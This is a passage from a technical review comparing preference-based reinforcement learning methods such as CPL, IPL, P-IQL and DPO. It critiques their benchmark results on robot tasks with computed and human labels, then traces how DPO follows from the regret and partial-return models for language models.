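| Average | 56.2 / 66.6 | 63.1 / 67.9 | 61.5 / 64.5 | 64.9 / 65.4 |

Hejna and colleagues state twice that CPL won on five of the six tasks, once about dense comparisons and once about sparse ones. The two statements seem to describe different inputs. The first follows a description of training from images, and CPL does lead on five tasks with dense comparisons and images, though its lead on "sweep into" is only 0.6 points and the team counts it as a tie elsewhere. The second concerns training from states, where CPL loses only on door opening. CPL won all six tasks with dense comparisons and states, and two with sparse comparisons and images.

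CPL also did more than copy the best behaviour in the data, since it beat two imitation methods on every task. Cloning the top 10% of attempts, as ranked by the true reward, gave an average success rate of 48%, and supervised fine-tuning on the preferred segments gave 51% to 54%.

### More comparisons per segment, and images

With states as input, CPL's average lead over P-IQL was 10 points on dense data and 5 on sparse data. Hejna and colleagues suggest that a contrastive loss benefits more from extra comparisons, because they include more informative pairs of good and bad segments. But the dense datasets contained only an eighth as much behaviour, so P-IQL may have done worse on them because it was trained on fewer situations.

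A more controlled test kept 5,000 segments fixed and increased the number of comparisons per segment. CPL improved on every task except plate sliding. P-IQL benefited less and sometimes got worse. On door opening, the reward model's loss was near zero with 2 comparisons per segment but ended near 0.16 with 16, so it was no longer fitting all the labels. The team had tuned every method at 10,000 comparisons and kept those settings throughout. Retuning a reward network is inconvenient, but an engineer with eight times as many labels would probably do it. Many comparisons per segment therefore favour CPL, but this test doesn't show by how much.

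A perfectly consistent judge could sort the 2,500 segments with about 25,000 comparisons, and the rest of the 3.1 million dense labels could be inferred from that ranking. People aren't perfectly consistent, so some of the inferred labels would be wrong.

CPL's lead over P-IQL nearly disappeared when the input changed from states to images. CPL's average fell by about 2 points, while P-IQL's rose by 5 points on dense data and 2 on sparse data. When training from images, the team shifted each one by a few random pixels, a form of data augmentation that isn't available for states, and they think this improved P-IQL's value estimates. The result weakens one argument for CPL, that reinforcement learning works poorly with high-dimensional input.

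### Computing cost and the comparison with PPO

When training from images, CPL used 2.1 million parameters and took 10.2 hours on one graphics card, compared with 9.6 million parameters and 16.5 hours for P-IQL.

The batch size may have made the difference in time larger than necessary. Hejna and colleagues gave every method the same batch size, and in this test a batch held 48 comparisons between 64-step segments, or 6,144 images. CPL needs whole segments, but the Q-learning part of P-IQL can train on single transitions and might have needed far fewer images per training step. The difference in parameters doesn't depend on the batch size.

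The team also tested proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF for language models. PPO didn't consistently beat CPL, even though it trained for an extra 3.84 million steps in the simulator, which brought its total data to 25 times CPL's on the dense datasets and 4 times CPL's on the sparse ones.

Hejna and colleagues say the comparison is unfair because PPO had much more data. PPO was also hard to tune on the long robot tasks. Its results depended heavily on the size of the penalty for drifting away from the pretrained policy, and the team spent a lot of time looking for settings that worked. PPO could collect new behaviour but received no new comparisons of it. Christiano and colleagues had found that a reward model becomes unreliable in this situation, so PPO's results don't show how well a reward-model method would do if it could keep getting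 new comparisons from the judge.

### Is the comparison with P-IQL fair?

The labels are based on regret, which CPL assumes and P-IQL doesn't. Hejna and colleagues argue that this should help P-IQL, which can learn the optimal advantage as its reward. They prove that using the exact advantage as the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, even with the entropy bonus. With limited labels, though, the advantage may be harder to learn than the original reward. Training both methods on the same segments with partial return labels would show how much the labeling rule matters, but the team didn't include this test.

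The scoring may also favour CPL. In the experiments with states, Hejna and colleagues ran 25 test attempts every 5,000 training steps. They averaged the results over eight neighbouring checkpoints and four training runs, then reported the highest point on the resulting curve. Choosing the highest point raises any method's score, but it probably raises CPL's more than P-IQL's, because supervised methods can overfit and then decline, while P-IQL tends to settle at a stable level. They chose this as a compromise, since scoring every method after a fixed amount of training could penalise CPL for running too long. But someone training a real robot from a fixed dataset must decide when to stop without such a curve.

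When Cho and colleagues later reran CPL on the original datasets, its averages were within a few points of the published ones. On four datasets of their own, however, P-IQL beat CPL by 12 to 18 points. CPL's lead therefore seems to be reproducible on the original data but to depend on how researchers collect behaviour and compute labels.

### IPL with 500 to 4,000 comparisons

Hejna and Sadigh tested IPL on five MetaWorld tasks with labels from a script. They trained it only on the compared segments. Both IPL and the baseline, P-IQL, used data augmentation that trains on random parts of each segment. The table gives success rates in per cent, with P-IQL first and IPL second. The averages are again calculated from the task results.

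| Task | 500 comparisons | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 66.0 / 53.3 | 49.3 / 60.1 | 54.7 / 70.2 | 78.3 / 90.2 |
| Drawer open | 65.9 / 62.1 | 87.2 / 78.7 | 89.7 / 89.5 | 94.6 / 96.6 |
| Sweep into | 33.0 / 34.5 | 46.2 / 48.2 | 63.2 / 58.8 | 70.8 / 65.9 |
| Plate slide | 54.6 / 52.9 | 57.2 / 55.8 | 23.9 / 55.4 | 55.2 / 54.9 |
| Assembly | 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.7 / 1.5 | 0.0 / 1.7 | 2.6 / 5.5 |
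| Average | 44.0 / 40.7 | 48.1 / 48.9 | 46.3 / 55.1 | 60.3 / 62.6 |

IPL is ahead in 11 of the 20 cases, but four of those 11 are in assembly, where neither method succeeded more than 6% of the time. Without assembly, it is ahead in 7 of 16. Hejna and Sadigh describe IPL as consistently better at button pressing, although it was almost 13 points behind with 500 comparisons.

More comparisons don't clearly favour either method. IPL overtook P-IQL at button pressing, but on "sweep into" it fell from a small lead to about 5 points behind. The large gap in the averages at 2,000 comparisons comes mostly from plate sliding, where P-IQL's success rate dropped to 24% and varied greatly between training runs. Hejna and Sadigh point out that they chose the pairs at random, so a larger dataset could happen to be harder to learn from.

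Both methods assume partial return and use the same offline algorithm, so this is the cleanest test here of whether a separate reward network matters. The similar results fit the convergence theorem, which predicts that both reach the same policy under ideal conditions. IPL's results varied less between training runs at three of the four dataset sizes. The scores again come from the best point on the averaged learning curves, which may favor IPL because its performance on other benchmarks often peaked early.

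Removing the reward network matters more when the networks must be very small. Hejna and Sadigh compared a version of IPL with about 14,000 parameters to a reward-model method of the same size. The reward-model method had to divide its parameters among more networks and could no longer fit the data well. It began to match IPL only when it had more parameters than IPL.

The IPL and CPL results shouldn't be compared with each other. IPL reached 90% at button pressing and CPL never exceeded 32%, but P-IQL scored 78% in the IPL study and at most 27% in the CPL study. For CPL, Hejna and colleagues used a modified benchmark that randomised the arm's starting position, and the policy that produced their button-pressing data rarely succeeded. These differences between datasets affected the scores much more than replacing P-IQL with IPL or CPL did.

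### A CPL loss trained on partial return labels

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* provides some evidence on what happens when the labels don't follow regret. Its algorithm, PreSA, learns from comparisons of how well a robot performs and from separate labels marking each segment as safe or unsafe. The researchers computed the comparisons from partial return but trained the policy with the version of CPL's loss that uses a reference policy.

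They justify this by arguing that, when rewards are dense, the optimal advantage is a reshaped reward with the same best policy. But two rewards with the same best policy can produce different labels. If the vacuum's reward is 0 for approaching the dock and −2 for retreating, partial return and regret give the same labels. If the reward is −1 for every move, partial return is the same for approaching and retreating, so CPL can't learn from comparing them. The mismatch is less harmful when rewards already reflect whether each action was good.

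For safety, PreSA gives each segment a score based on how much more likely its actions are under the trained policy than under the reference policy:

$$\psi(\sigma) = \beta\sum_t \gamma^t\left[\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t) - \log\pi_0(a_t|s_t)\right], \qquad P(y \mid \sigma) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-y(\psi(\sigma) - z)}}$$

Here π₀ is the reference policy, β sets the scale and z is the average score. The label y is +1 for a safe segment and −1 for an unsafe one. If a segment scores 2 above average, the correct label has a probability of 88% if the segment is safe and 12% if it is unsafe. PreSA minimises CPL's loss while requiring the average probability of the correct label to be at least δ. During training, the weight on this requirement rises when the average is below δ and falls when it is above.

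The main baseline fits a reward model and a cost model, then trains a policy with an algorithm designed for safety limits. Both methods used 10,000 comparisons per task. The table shows normalised rewards and costs, and a cost below 1 counts as safe.

| Task group | Baseline: reward | Baseline: cost | PreSA: reward | PreSA: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym | 0.24 | 1.50 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| BulletGym | 0.53 | 1.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
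| MetaDrive | 0.39 | 1.28 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

The baseline earned more reward in every group, but often by breaking the safety limit. Of the 17 tasks with individual results, PreSA was safe on 14 and the baseline on 4. On the 4 tasks where both were safe, each method earned more reward on 2, so PreSA had no clear advantage in reward.

The threshold δ gives designers some control over the cost. On a task where a drone flies in a circle, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the cost from 2.21 to 0.72, while the reward fell only from 0.60 to 0.54. The researchers also call PreSA robust to the temperature α, but their results include an exception. On a task where a ball has to run, the cost was about 0.1 at α = 0.4 and α = 0.8, but 2.8 at α = 0.6.

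These experiments show that a CPL-style loss can learn useful behaviour from partial return labels. They don't show how much the mismatch reduces performance, because they had no matching set of regret labels and the safety labels also shaped the policy. Plain CPL was a baseline only in a separate driving test with human labels. In that test, 77% of its drives were safe, compared with 85% for PreSA and 63% for the method with reward and cost models.

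### Learning from unlabelled exploration

CPL's original data came from policies that already succeeded fairly often. Yang and colleagues tested other methods on much less purposeful behaviour, from an algorithm that explores by seeking unfamiliar situations. Each dataset had 5 million steps and 2,000 comparisons of 200-step segments, with labels computed from the true partial return. Their method, FB-PbRL, first learns how the environment works from unlabelled data before using the comparisons.

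In the first stage, a network B turns each state into a list of features. A second network F predicts the discounted total of each feature from a given state and action. These totals are much like the successor features that Knox and colleagues used, except that nobody has to choose the features by hand. A task is a list of weights z for the features, and its Q-values are F · z. Pretraining covers many possible tasks, each with its own policy.

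In the second stage, the method searches for the weights that best explain the comparisons:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{z\cdot b_1}}{e^{z\cdot b_1} + e^{z\cdot b_2}}$$

Here b₁ and b₂ are the average features of the two segments. The full method rescales z and b to a common length and adjusts B, F and the policy during the search.

In this formula, z · B(s) serves as a reward for state s, so the method is a version of the partial return model with a very simple reward function on top of pretrained features, although Yang and colleagues describe it as learning without a reward model. Pretraining also provides Q-values for each candidate z, so the same system could in principle estimate regret, the computationally demanding step in the first regret algorithm, but the team didn't try this.

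They compared FB-PbRL with five earlier methods, but not with CPL or IPL. DPPO and OPPO train a policy without a reward model, while OPRL, CLARIFY and LiRE fit one. The table gives the average return over four tasks in each environment, calculated from the individual scores. The highest possible return is about 1,000.

| Environment | DPPO | OPPO | OPRL | CLARIFY | LiRE | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
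| Cheetah | 202 | 251 | 276 | 272 | 313 | 622 |
| Walker | 242 | 247 | 254 | 249 | 233 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 309 | 569 | 631 | 603 | 379 | 847 |
| Point mass | 16 | 24 | 337 | 318 | 102 | 571 |

DPPO and OPPO do worse than OPRL in every environment, and they barely learn anything on the point-mass tasks, where a dot must reach a goal in a four-room maze. One likely reason is that both methods imitate recorded behaviour in some form, and little of this behaviour is worth imitating. CPL's regulariser also keeps the policy close to the data, so CPL might have similar trouble, but this experiment doesn't test it. OPRL and CLARIFY also had the advantage of choosing which pairs to label, so their reward models aren't the only reason they did better.

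An ablation separates the benefit of pretraining from that of dropping the reward model. Yang and colleagues gave the same pretrained system a conventional reward model fitted to the comparisons. It scored 537 on Cheetah, 601 on Walker and 714 on Quadruped, below FB-PbRL but above all five earlier methods. With a reward model, the system therefore keeps most of FB-PbRL's gain over the best earlier method on Cheetah and Walker, but less than half of it on Quadruped.

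Pretraining also reduces the number of labels needed. In a variant of the Quadruped test that compared shorter segments, cutting the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%. In the original set-up, FB-PbRL outperformed the earlier methods even when the researchers reversed 20% of the labels. On Walker, it overtook the strongest earlier method after about an hour of adaptation, not counting pretraining.

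Unlabelled data helps only if it covers the right situations. FB-PbRL scored 6 on reaching the bottom-right room of the maze, compared with 78 for CLARIFY. Yang and colleagues blame the low score on uneven coverage in the exploration data and the limited information in the comparisons. The coverage constant C in Ren and Xie's bound reflects a similar problem, since no number of comparisons can make up for behaviour missing from the dataset.

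### Choosing which pairs to label

Methods with value estimates can also save labels by choosing better comparisons. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward model and reports strong results on MetaWorld with as few as ten comparisons. It trains several reward functions and a value function for each, then has the judge compare the pair of trajectories for which two value functions disagree most about the difference in value.

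Suppose one value function gives two trajectories values of 10 and 5, and another gives them 4 and 5. The gaps are 5 and −1, so the functions disagree about which trajectory is better, and the judge's answer will help decide between them. If the values were 10 and 8 under one function and 4 and 2 under the other, both gaps would be 2, and the answer would provide little evidence about which function is right.

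OPRIDE also lowers the discount factor where its value estimates vary widely, so that uncertain predictions about the distant future influence the policy less. IPL already learns a Q-function, and the disagreement among several copies of it could be used to measure this uncertainty. CPL doesn't learn a value function, so it would need another measure of uncertainty, such as how differently several trained policies score the same pair of segments.

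## Benchmarks with human labels: walking and grasping tasks

Computed labels follow a formula exactly, so they can't show how well CPL and IPL learn from human choices. The usual test of this is a set of human comparisons that Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) released with *Preference Transformer*.

### What the judges compared

The walking datasets come from D4RL, a public collection for offline reinforcement learning. They cover two simulated robots, the one-legged hopper and the two-legged walker. Each robot has a "medium-replay" dataset, which contains the practice runs of a partly trained policy, and a "medium-expert" dataset, which contains equal amounts of expert and weaker behaviour. In the grasping tasks, a robot arm lifts a cube or puts a drinks can in a bin. People controlled the arm remotely to record the data, and each task has one dataset from a skilled operator and one from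 six operators of mixed skill.

The judges compared 500 pairs of clips for each medium-replay and mixed-skill dataset, and 100 pairs for each of the others. Most clips lasted 100 steps, or about three seconds. Kim and colleagues say labelling took at most ten minutes for most datasets, but this can't be right for all of them, because 500 comparisons in ten minutes would leave 1.2 seconds per pair.

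The researchers labelled the clips themselves, following written rules, because they wanted reliable labels from people familiar with the robots. For the hopper, they preferred the clip in which the robot travelled further without wasting energy, but marked a clip down if the robot landed unsteadily. The walker rule was almost the same, with penalties for an abnormal gait or an imminent fall. For the arm, they looked first at whether it grasped the object and used the distance the object moved to break ties.

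These judgments often differed from labels computed from partial return. In a maze task from the same study, a four-legged robot that was closer to the goal but had flipped over had the higher partial return, while the human judge preferred the one still on its feet.

### A reward model with memory

Kim and colleagues built a new reward model, Preference Transformer, to handle such judgments. It keeps the logistic formula but replaces partial return with a weighted sum:

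$$U(\sigma) = \sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t$$

The reward r̂ at step t can depend on everything earlier in the clip, and the weight w on the whole clip. If a robot walks well and then stumbles, the model can give the stumble most of the weight. It can also learn tasks in which history matters. With 300 comparisons, the hopper learned to do a double backflip. This didn't work with an ordinary reward model, which couldn't count rotations, a limitation CPL and IPL share.

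The policy then trains on r̂, without the weights, using implicit Q-learning. Hejna and Sadigh object that this algorithm assumes the reward depends only on the current state and action, which is no longer true.

### IPL on eight datasets

Hejna and Sadigh compared IPL with their own version of P-IQL, using the same offline algorithm and data augmentation for both. The table shows normalised scores for walking, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert, and percentage success rates for grasping. The IPL and P-IQL scores are averages over five runs at the end of training. The other two methods' scores come from Kim and colleagues, and the bottom row is calculated from the results above it.

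| Dataset | True reward | Preference Transformer | P-IQL | IPL | IPL without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 83.1 | 84.5 | 70.2 | 73.6 | 10.4 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 73.6 | 69.0 | 103.0 | 74.5 | 52.8 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 73.1 | 71.3 | 68.8 | 59.9 | 4.9 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 107.8 | 110.1 | 109.1 | 108.5 | 58.8 |
| Lift cube, skilled | 96.8 | 91.8 | 98.8 | 97.6 | 85.2 |
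| Lift cube, mixed | 86.8 | 86.8 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 52.6 |
| Move can, skilled | 74.5 | 69.7 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 25.4 |
| Move can, mixed | 56.3 | 50.5 | 53.6 | 57.6 | 13.8 |
| Average | 81.5 | 79.2 | 83.7 | 79.2 | 38.0 |

IPL beats P-IQL on two datasets and comes within 5% of it on four others. It falls well behind on hopper medium-expert and walker medium-replay, and these two datasets account for the whole gap in their averages. On the other six, IPL averages 83.2 and P-IQL averages 83.0. IPL also matches Preference Transformer's overall average with less than a tenth of the parameters.

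The convergence theorem predicts that IPL and P-IQL reach the same policy under ideal conditions, so the two results where IPL did worse are probably due to the practical algorithm, in which the implicit reward keeps changing during training. IPL's performance often peaked before training ended, and with early stopping it would have outperformed Preference Transformer on hopper medium-replay. But choosing when to stop requires test runs on the robot.

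The IPL paper also presents IPL as the more consistent method, since its standard deviation between training runs averaged 4.8 points, compared with 8.2 for P-IQL. Nearly all of this difference comes from one dataset, hopper medium-replay, where P-IQL's standard deviation was 35. Without that dataset, the averages are 4.5 for IPL and 4.4 for P-IQL, so the results don't show that a reward network generally makes training less consistent.

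### What happens without the penalty

The last column of the table shows IPL without the penalty on squared implicit rewards. The average falls by more than half, and the walker barely moves in the medium-replay test. Hejna and Sadigh think the upward drift in Q-values described earlier was the cause. The penalty's exact weight seems to matter little, since moderate changes had small effects. P-IQL, by contrast, was sometimes sensitive to how long its reward network trained. Too little training hurt it on walker medium-replay, and too much hurt it on walker medium-expert.

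Data augmentation mattered less overall, and IPL averaged 74.2 without it. Hejna and Sadigh describe the benefit as strong for grasping and minor for walking, but the largest effect was on a walking dataset, hopper medium-expert, where augmentation raised the score from 51.3 to 74.5. With XQL in place of implicit Q-learning, IPL averaged 72.8, scoring higher on hopper medium-replay but much lower on both medium-expert datasets. IPL can work with different offline algorithms, but the choice of algorithm can matter more than whether there is a reward network.

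### CPL on four datasets

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on the walking datasets only.

| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |

CPL beats P-IQL on three datasets, by about 20 points on hopper medium-expert, but is 23 points behind on walker medium-replay. Its lead on hopper medium-expert depends partly on the baseline, because Hejna and colleagues ran P-IQL without data augmentation to treat all methods alike. Hejna and Sadigh's version, with augmentation, had reached 103.0 on the same data. That score also came from the end of training, whereas the CPL study reported the highest point on each averaged learning curve.

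One hundred comparisons cover only 200 clips, so Hejna and colleagues labeled many more pairs from the full dataset for CPL. They did this with DPPO's preference predictor, the learned classifier of whole clips described earlier.

This classifier adds settings to tune and can make mistakes. The experiment shows that CPL can work without a reward or value function when people supply few labels, but because it also used the classifier, it doesn't show that a policy network and 100 human comparisons are enough.

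### Did a fixed rule cause the weak result?

Hejna and colleagues suggest that CPL did badly on walker medium-replay because the labels may not follow regret. Kim and colleagues had told them that one person labelled this dataset using a rule chosen in advance.

This is possible, but a fixed rule doesn't necessarily conflict with regret. Marking down a robot that is about to fall accounts for what happens after the clip, as regret does and partial return doesn't. Preferring the longer distance is closer to partial return, since the true reward depends mainly on forward speed. The written rules mix both criteria and are nearly identical for the hopper and the walker. If the rules were the problem, CPL should also have struggled with the hopper, but it did well there.

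DPPO's results are further evidence against the explanation. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) ran DPPO on the same four datasets in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*. It scored 69.0 and 108.1 on the hopper datasets and 47.2 and 108.7 on the walker datasets, with medium-replay first in each pair. CPL's scores are all within 4 points of these. DPPO isn't based on regret, but Hejna and colleagues built CPL's version for these tests from DPPO's code, mainly changing the loss and making the policy probabilistic. The weakness on walker medium-replay could therefore come from the shared classifier, or from fitting a policy directly to data with a lot of poor behaviour. The comparison isn't decisive, because the studies scored their methods differently and DPPO's results on walker medium-replay varied by 28 points between runs.

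IPL also performed worse than P-IQL on walker medium-replay. Both methods assume partial return, so a mismatch between the labels and the regret model can't explain the gap.

Existing data could test the explanation more directly. The true reward is known, so researchers could calculate partial return for each of the 500 labelled pairs, estimate regret with an expert's critic, and check which better predicts the judge's choices. If the explanation is right, regret should predict the walker labels clearly worse than the hopper labels. Researchers could then train CPL on the same clips, once with labels computed from regret and once with labels computed from partial return. If CPL recovered only with regret labels, the judge's rule would be a likely cause. If it did badly with both, the cause would be the algorithm or the recorded behaviour. New labels from several people given no written rule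 would show whether the problem also arises with ordinary judgments.

### Newer reward models

Other researchers kept the reward model and tried to learn more from each comparison. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, addressed how luck can mislead a reward model. In their example, a risky action leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state 90% of the time, while a safe action always leads to a neutral state. If most of the labelled clips of the risky action happen to show it succeeding, an ordinary reward model will favour it.

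The method first trains a network on unlabelled behaviour to compress the next few steps into a short code. It then fits a reward that depends on the state, the action and this code, so a risky action can have a different reward when it succeeds than when it fails. To score an action for training, the method samples several likely futures and averages their rewards. If the risky action has a 10% chance of success, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, its average reward is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, below the safe action's 0.

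Unlike the regret model, Hindsight Preference Learning lets people judge outcomes. The learner then averages over possible outcomes, whose probabilities it can estimate from unlabelled data. This makes the pipeline more complicated, because it needs networks to encode, reconstruct and predict the future as well as the reward model.

Rajaram and colleagues were more concerned with wrong labels. Their method, SARA, splits the pairs into a set of preferred clips and a set of rejected clips. A transformer learns to summarise each set as a vector, keeping the two vectors far apart. The reward at each step is the similarity between the behaviour so far and the preferred set's vector, and implicit Q-learning trains the policy on this reward. A wrong label puts one unusual clip in a large set, whereas in ordinary reward-model training it reverses a comparison.

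To test this, the researchers randomly reversed some of the human labels. The table gives average scores over the four walking datasets, calculated from the individual results.

| Labels reversed | Preference Transformer | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.1 | 83.3 | 87.9 |
| 10% | 87.3 | 81.8 | 88.9 |
| 20% | 74.8 | 61.8 | 88.2 |
| 40% | 66.8 | 56.1 | 81.6 |

SARA has little advantage with the original labels, but its performance drops much less when many are wrong. A version that compared individual clips and then fitted an ordinary reward model did worse on both medium-replay datasets, so summarising whole sets seems to be part of the reason. SARA loses information by breaking up the pairs, because a mediocre clip counts as preferred if it was only compared with a terrible one. Randomly reversing labels also only roughly imitates human error, which is probably more common when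 two clips are close in quality.

With 20% of the labels reversed, DPPO's score on hopper medium-expert fell from 108 to 29. CPL may also be sensitive to wrong labels because it shares a classifier with DPPO, but the study didn't include CPL or IPL.

### Can the benchmark tell methods apart?

The same baseline scored very differently when different teams ran it. On hopper medium-replay, with the same human labels, an ordinary reward model followed by implicit Q-learning scored 11.6 in Kim and colleagues' experiments, 70.2 in Hejna and Sadigh's, and 60.2 in Hejna and colleagues'. Hejna and Sadigh credit careful tuning and data augmentation for their higher score. Much of the problem in Kim and colleagues' experiments was evidently the implementation, though they had taken their low score as a sign that ordinary reward models work poorly with human judgments.

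Random variation makes smaller gaps hard to interpret. A standard deviation of 20 points between training runs is common on the hopper datasets. With that much variation, a 10-point difference between two methods reaches two standard errors only if each method is run about 32 times. The studies that state a number used five to eight runs. Every run also used the same labels, so the reported variation does not include differences that would come from using another judge or another sample of clips.

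On some datasets, scores hardly depend on the labels. On walker medium-expert, DPPO and SARA still scored about 109 after Rajaram and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels. Preference Transformer scored 94, although its learned reward had a slightly negative correlation with the true one. On hopper medium-expert, training on the true reward gave only 73.6 in the original study, well below P-IQL's later score of 103.0. A high score on these datasets therefore doesn't prove that a method learned the judge's preferences.

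Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, found a similar disconnect on 12 D4RL datasets, including hopper and walker ones. They fitted reward models in five ways, using 60 computed labels per dataset, and the models differed markedly in how accurately they predicted new comparisons. But policies trained on the learned rewards with implicit Q-learning performed similarly on average for all five methods, and as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward.

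This may be partly because the accuracy measure penalises a model for being too confident or not confident enough. Doubling every reward changes the predicted probabilities but not which policy is best, and Zhou and Biyik rescaled the rewards before training anyway. The result means that a better model of the judge won't necessarily produce a better score, though not that any reward would do. CPL could describe people's choices more accurately than P-IQL and still score no better on such a benchmark.

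Zhou and Biyik explain that if a dataset contains only expert behaviour, an offline algorithm can largely ignore the reward and imitate the data. To test whether the reward mattered, they also trained policies with every reward set to zero. On most of their datasets, these policies did worse than ones trained on the true reward. Neither the CPL nor the IPL study reports this control for the human-labelled datasets. It would show how much each score depends on the preferences.

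## Evidence from language models

Most experience with training on comparisons without a reward model comes from language models, where DPO is the standard method. DPO is a special case of CPL and closely related to IPL, but its success isn't necessarily strong evidence for either, because DPO applies to a situation in which the partial return and regret models make identical predictions.

### Two routes to DPO

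In the usual set-up, a judge compares two responses to the same prompt. We can treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action. Each segment is then one step long, both segments start in the same state, and nothing follows either one.

With one step, there is nothing to sum or discount, so the version of CPL's loss with a reference policy (usually the model before preference training) becomes

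$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\sum \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the chosen and rejected responses, and β serves the same function as CPL's temperature α. Suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. The model then assigns the judge's choice a probability of 80% at β = 1 but only 53% at β = 0.1, so training with the lower β will push the two responses' probabilities much further apart.

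The route from IPL starts with the implicit reward. With no next state to subtract, it equals the Q-value, and IPL's Q-network is simply a reward model. To get from there to DPO, we need the best policy for that reward when a penalty keeps the policy close to the reference:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

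The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses, and the partial return model turns into DPO's loss. (IPL's penalty on squared rewards has no counterpart in DPO.)

The two derivations start from competing theories of human judgment and arrive at the same formula. Suppose two responses to a prompt have rewards of 3 and 1, and the prompt has an optimal value of 5. Their regrets are then 2 and 4. The rewards and the regrets both differ by 2, so both models give the better response an 88% chance of being preferred. No number of such comparisons can show which theory is right, so DPO's success is not evidence for the regret theory.

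### A conversation treated as a single step

The theories also differ when a conversation has several turns. To train chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepMind's Sparrow, developers fitted a reward to comparisons of single responses, then trained the model to maximise the reward of its next response alone. In their 2023 follow-up, Knox and colleagues point out that this is odd, because it amounts to setting the discount factor to zero although users talk to these systems over many turns.

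Suppose someone writes that their laptop won't start. A generic list of fixes has a reward of 2 and ends the conversation. A clarifying question has a reward of 0 but leads to a correct diagnosis with a reward of 5 on the next turn. With γ = 0.9, asking the question has a discounted return of 4.5, so it is the better choice. If judges follow partial return, they prefer the list, and a model that maximises only the immediate reward will not ask the question.

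If judges follow regret, they compare the question's advantage of 0 with the list's advantage of −2.5 and choose the question about 92% of the time. The fitted function then estimates the optimal advantage, so choosing the highest-scoring response is correct for any discount factor. The training code stays the same, and only the interpretation of the learned function changes.

This makes the standard practice more coherent, but it doesn't show that judges think this way. To produce these labels, a judge has to see that a question will help later, and many may instead favor the response that looks more helpful now. Knox and colleagues also acknowledge that a developer who wants a reward function for whole conversations, so that the model can learn from how they turn out, would still need a regret-based reward learner, and that the known one is hard to scale to a language model.

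Their argument is about turns, not tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time). Generating a response token by token amounts to choosing one large action, because the user doesn't reply until the response is finished.

### Every token as an action

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as an action and the prompt plus everything written so far as the state. It inverts the Bellman equation, as IPL does, and then replaces Q-values with log-probabilities, as CPL does. The reward for a token becomes β times its log-probability ratio, plus the value of the state before the token, minus the value of the state after it.

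When we add up these rewards over a response, every value in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The value after the last token is zero because the response is over. What remains is

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = V^*(s_0) + \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

Both responses start from the same prompt, so V*(s₀) cancels. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the result is the same DPO loss as before. Each term in the sum is the optimal advantage of one token if the reward includes the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO can learn the best policy for any per-token reward, as long as the responses start in the same state and run to the end.

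If a judge compares unfinished responses, the value of the last state isn't zero, and a learner that assumes partial return must account for it. CPL doesn't need a separate term for that value because regret already includes it.

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether DPO assigns credit to the right tokens, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about negotiating the salary for an entry-level job, then changed the offer from $38,000 to $250,000 and the job to a management position. The model's token scores identified both errors and barely changed for most other tokens, even though judges had compared only whole summaries. This result is encouraging, but one example doesn't show how often the scores are right.

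They also tested the theory by searching for high-probability summaries, which should be equivalent to searching for high reward. Keeping five candidate texts at each step instead of one improved the win rate against the preferred human-data summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and eventually worse. The same thing happens when a policy exploits a flawed reward model, so the problem can occur even without a reward network.

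The token view also explains why DPO often makes the chosen responses less probable. The average log-ratio over the reference policy's own responses equals minus the KL divergence between the reference and the trained policy, so it must fall as the two move apart. For example, if the reference gives two responses 50% each and training changes this to 80% and 20%, the log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, which average −0.22. Developers often build the reference by imitating the chosen responses, and the average then falls for those responses. Rafailov and colleagues saw the same pattern in CPL on the robot bin-picking task. The lost probability goes to responses outside the data, much as the vacuum's leftover probability could go to the stairs.

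### RePO: regret with a reference policy

Kim and colleagues, who adapted PPL to language models, have tested a loss that does differ from DPO. Regret-based preference optimisation (RePO) keeps PPL's behaviour regret, which assumes that the behaviour policy μ continues after each action, but replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for leaving a reference policy:

$$-\text{Reg}^{\mu}(s,a) = \alpha\left(\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)} - \bar D(\mu\|\pi^*;s,a)\right)$$

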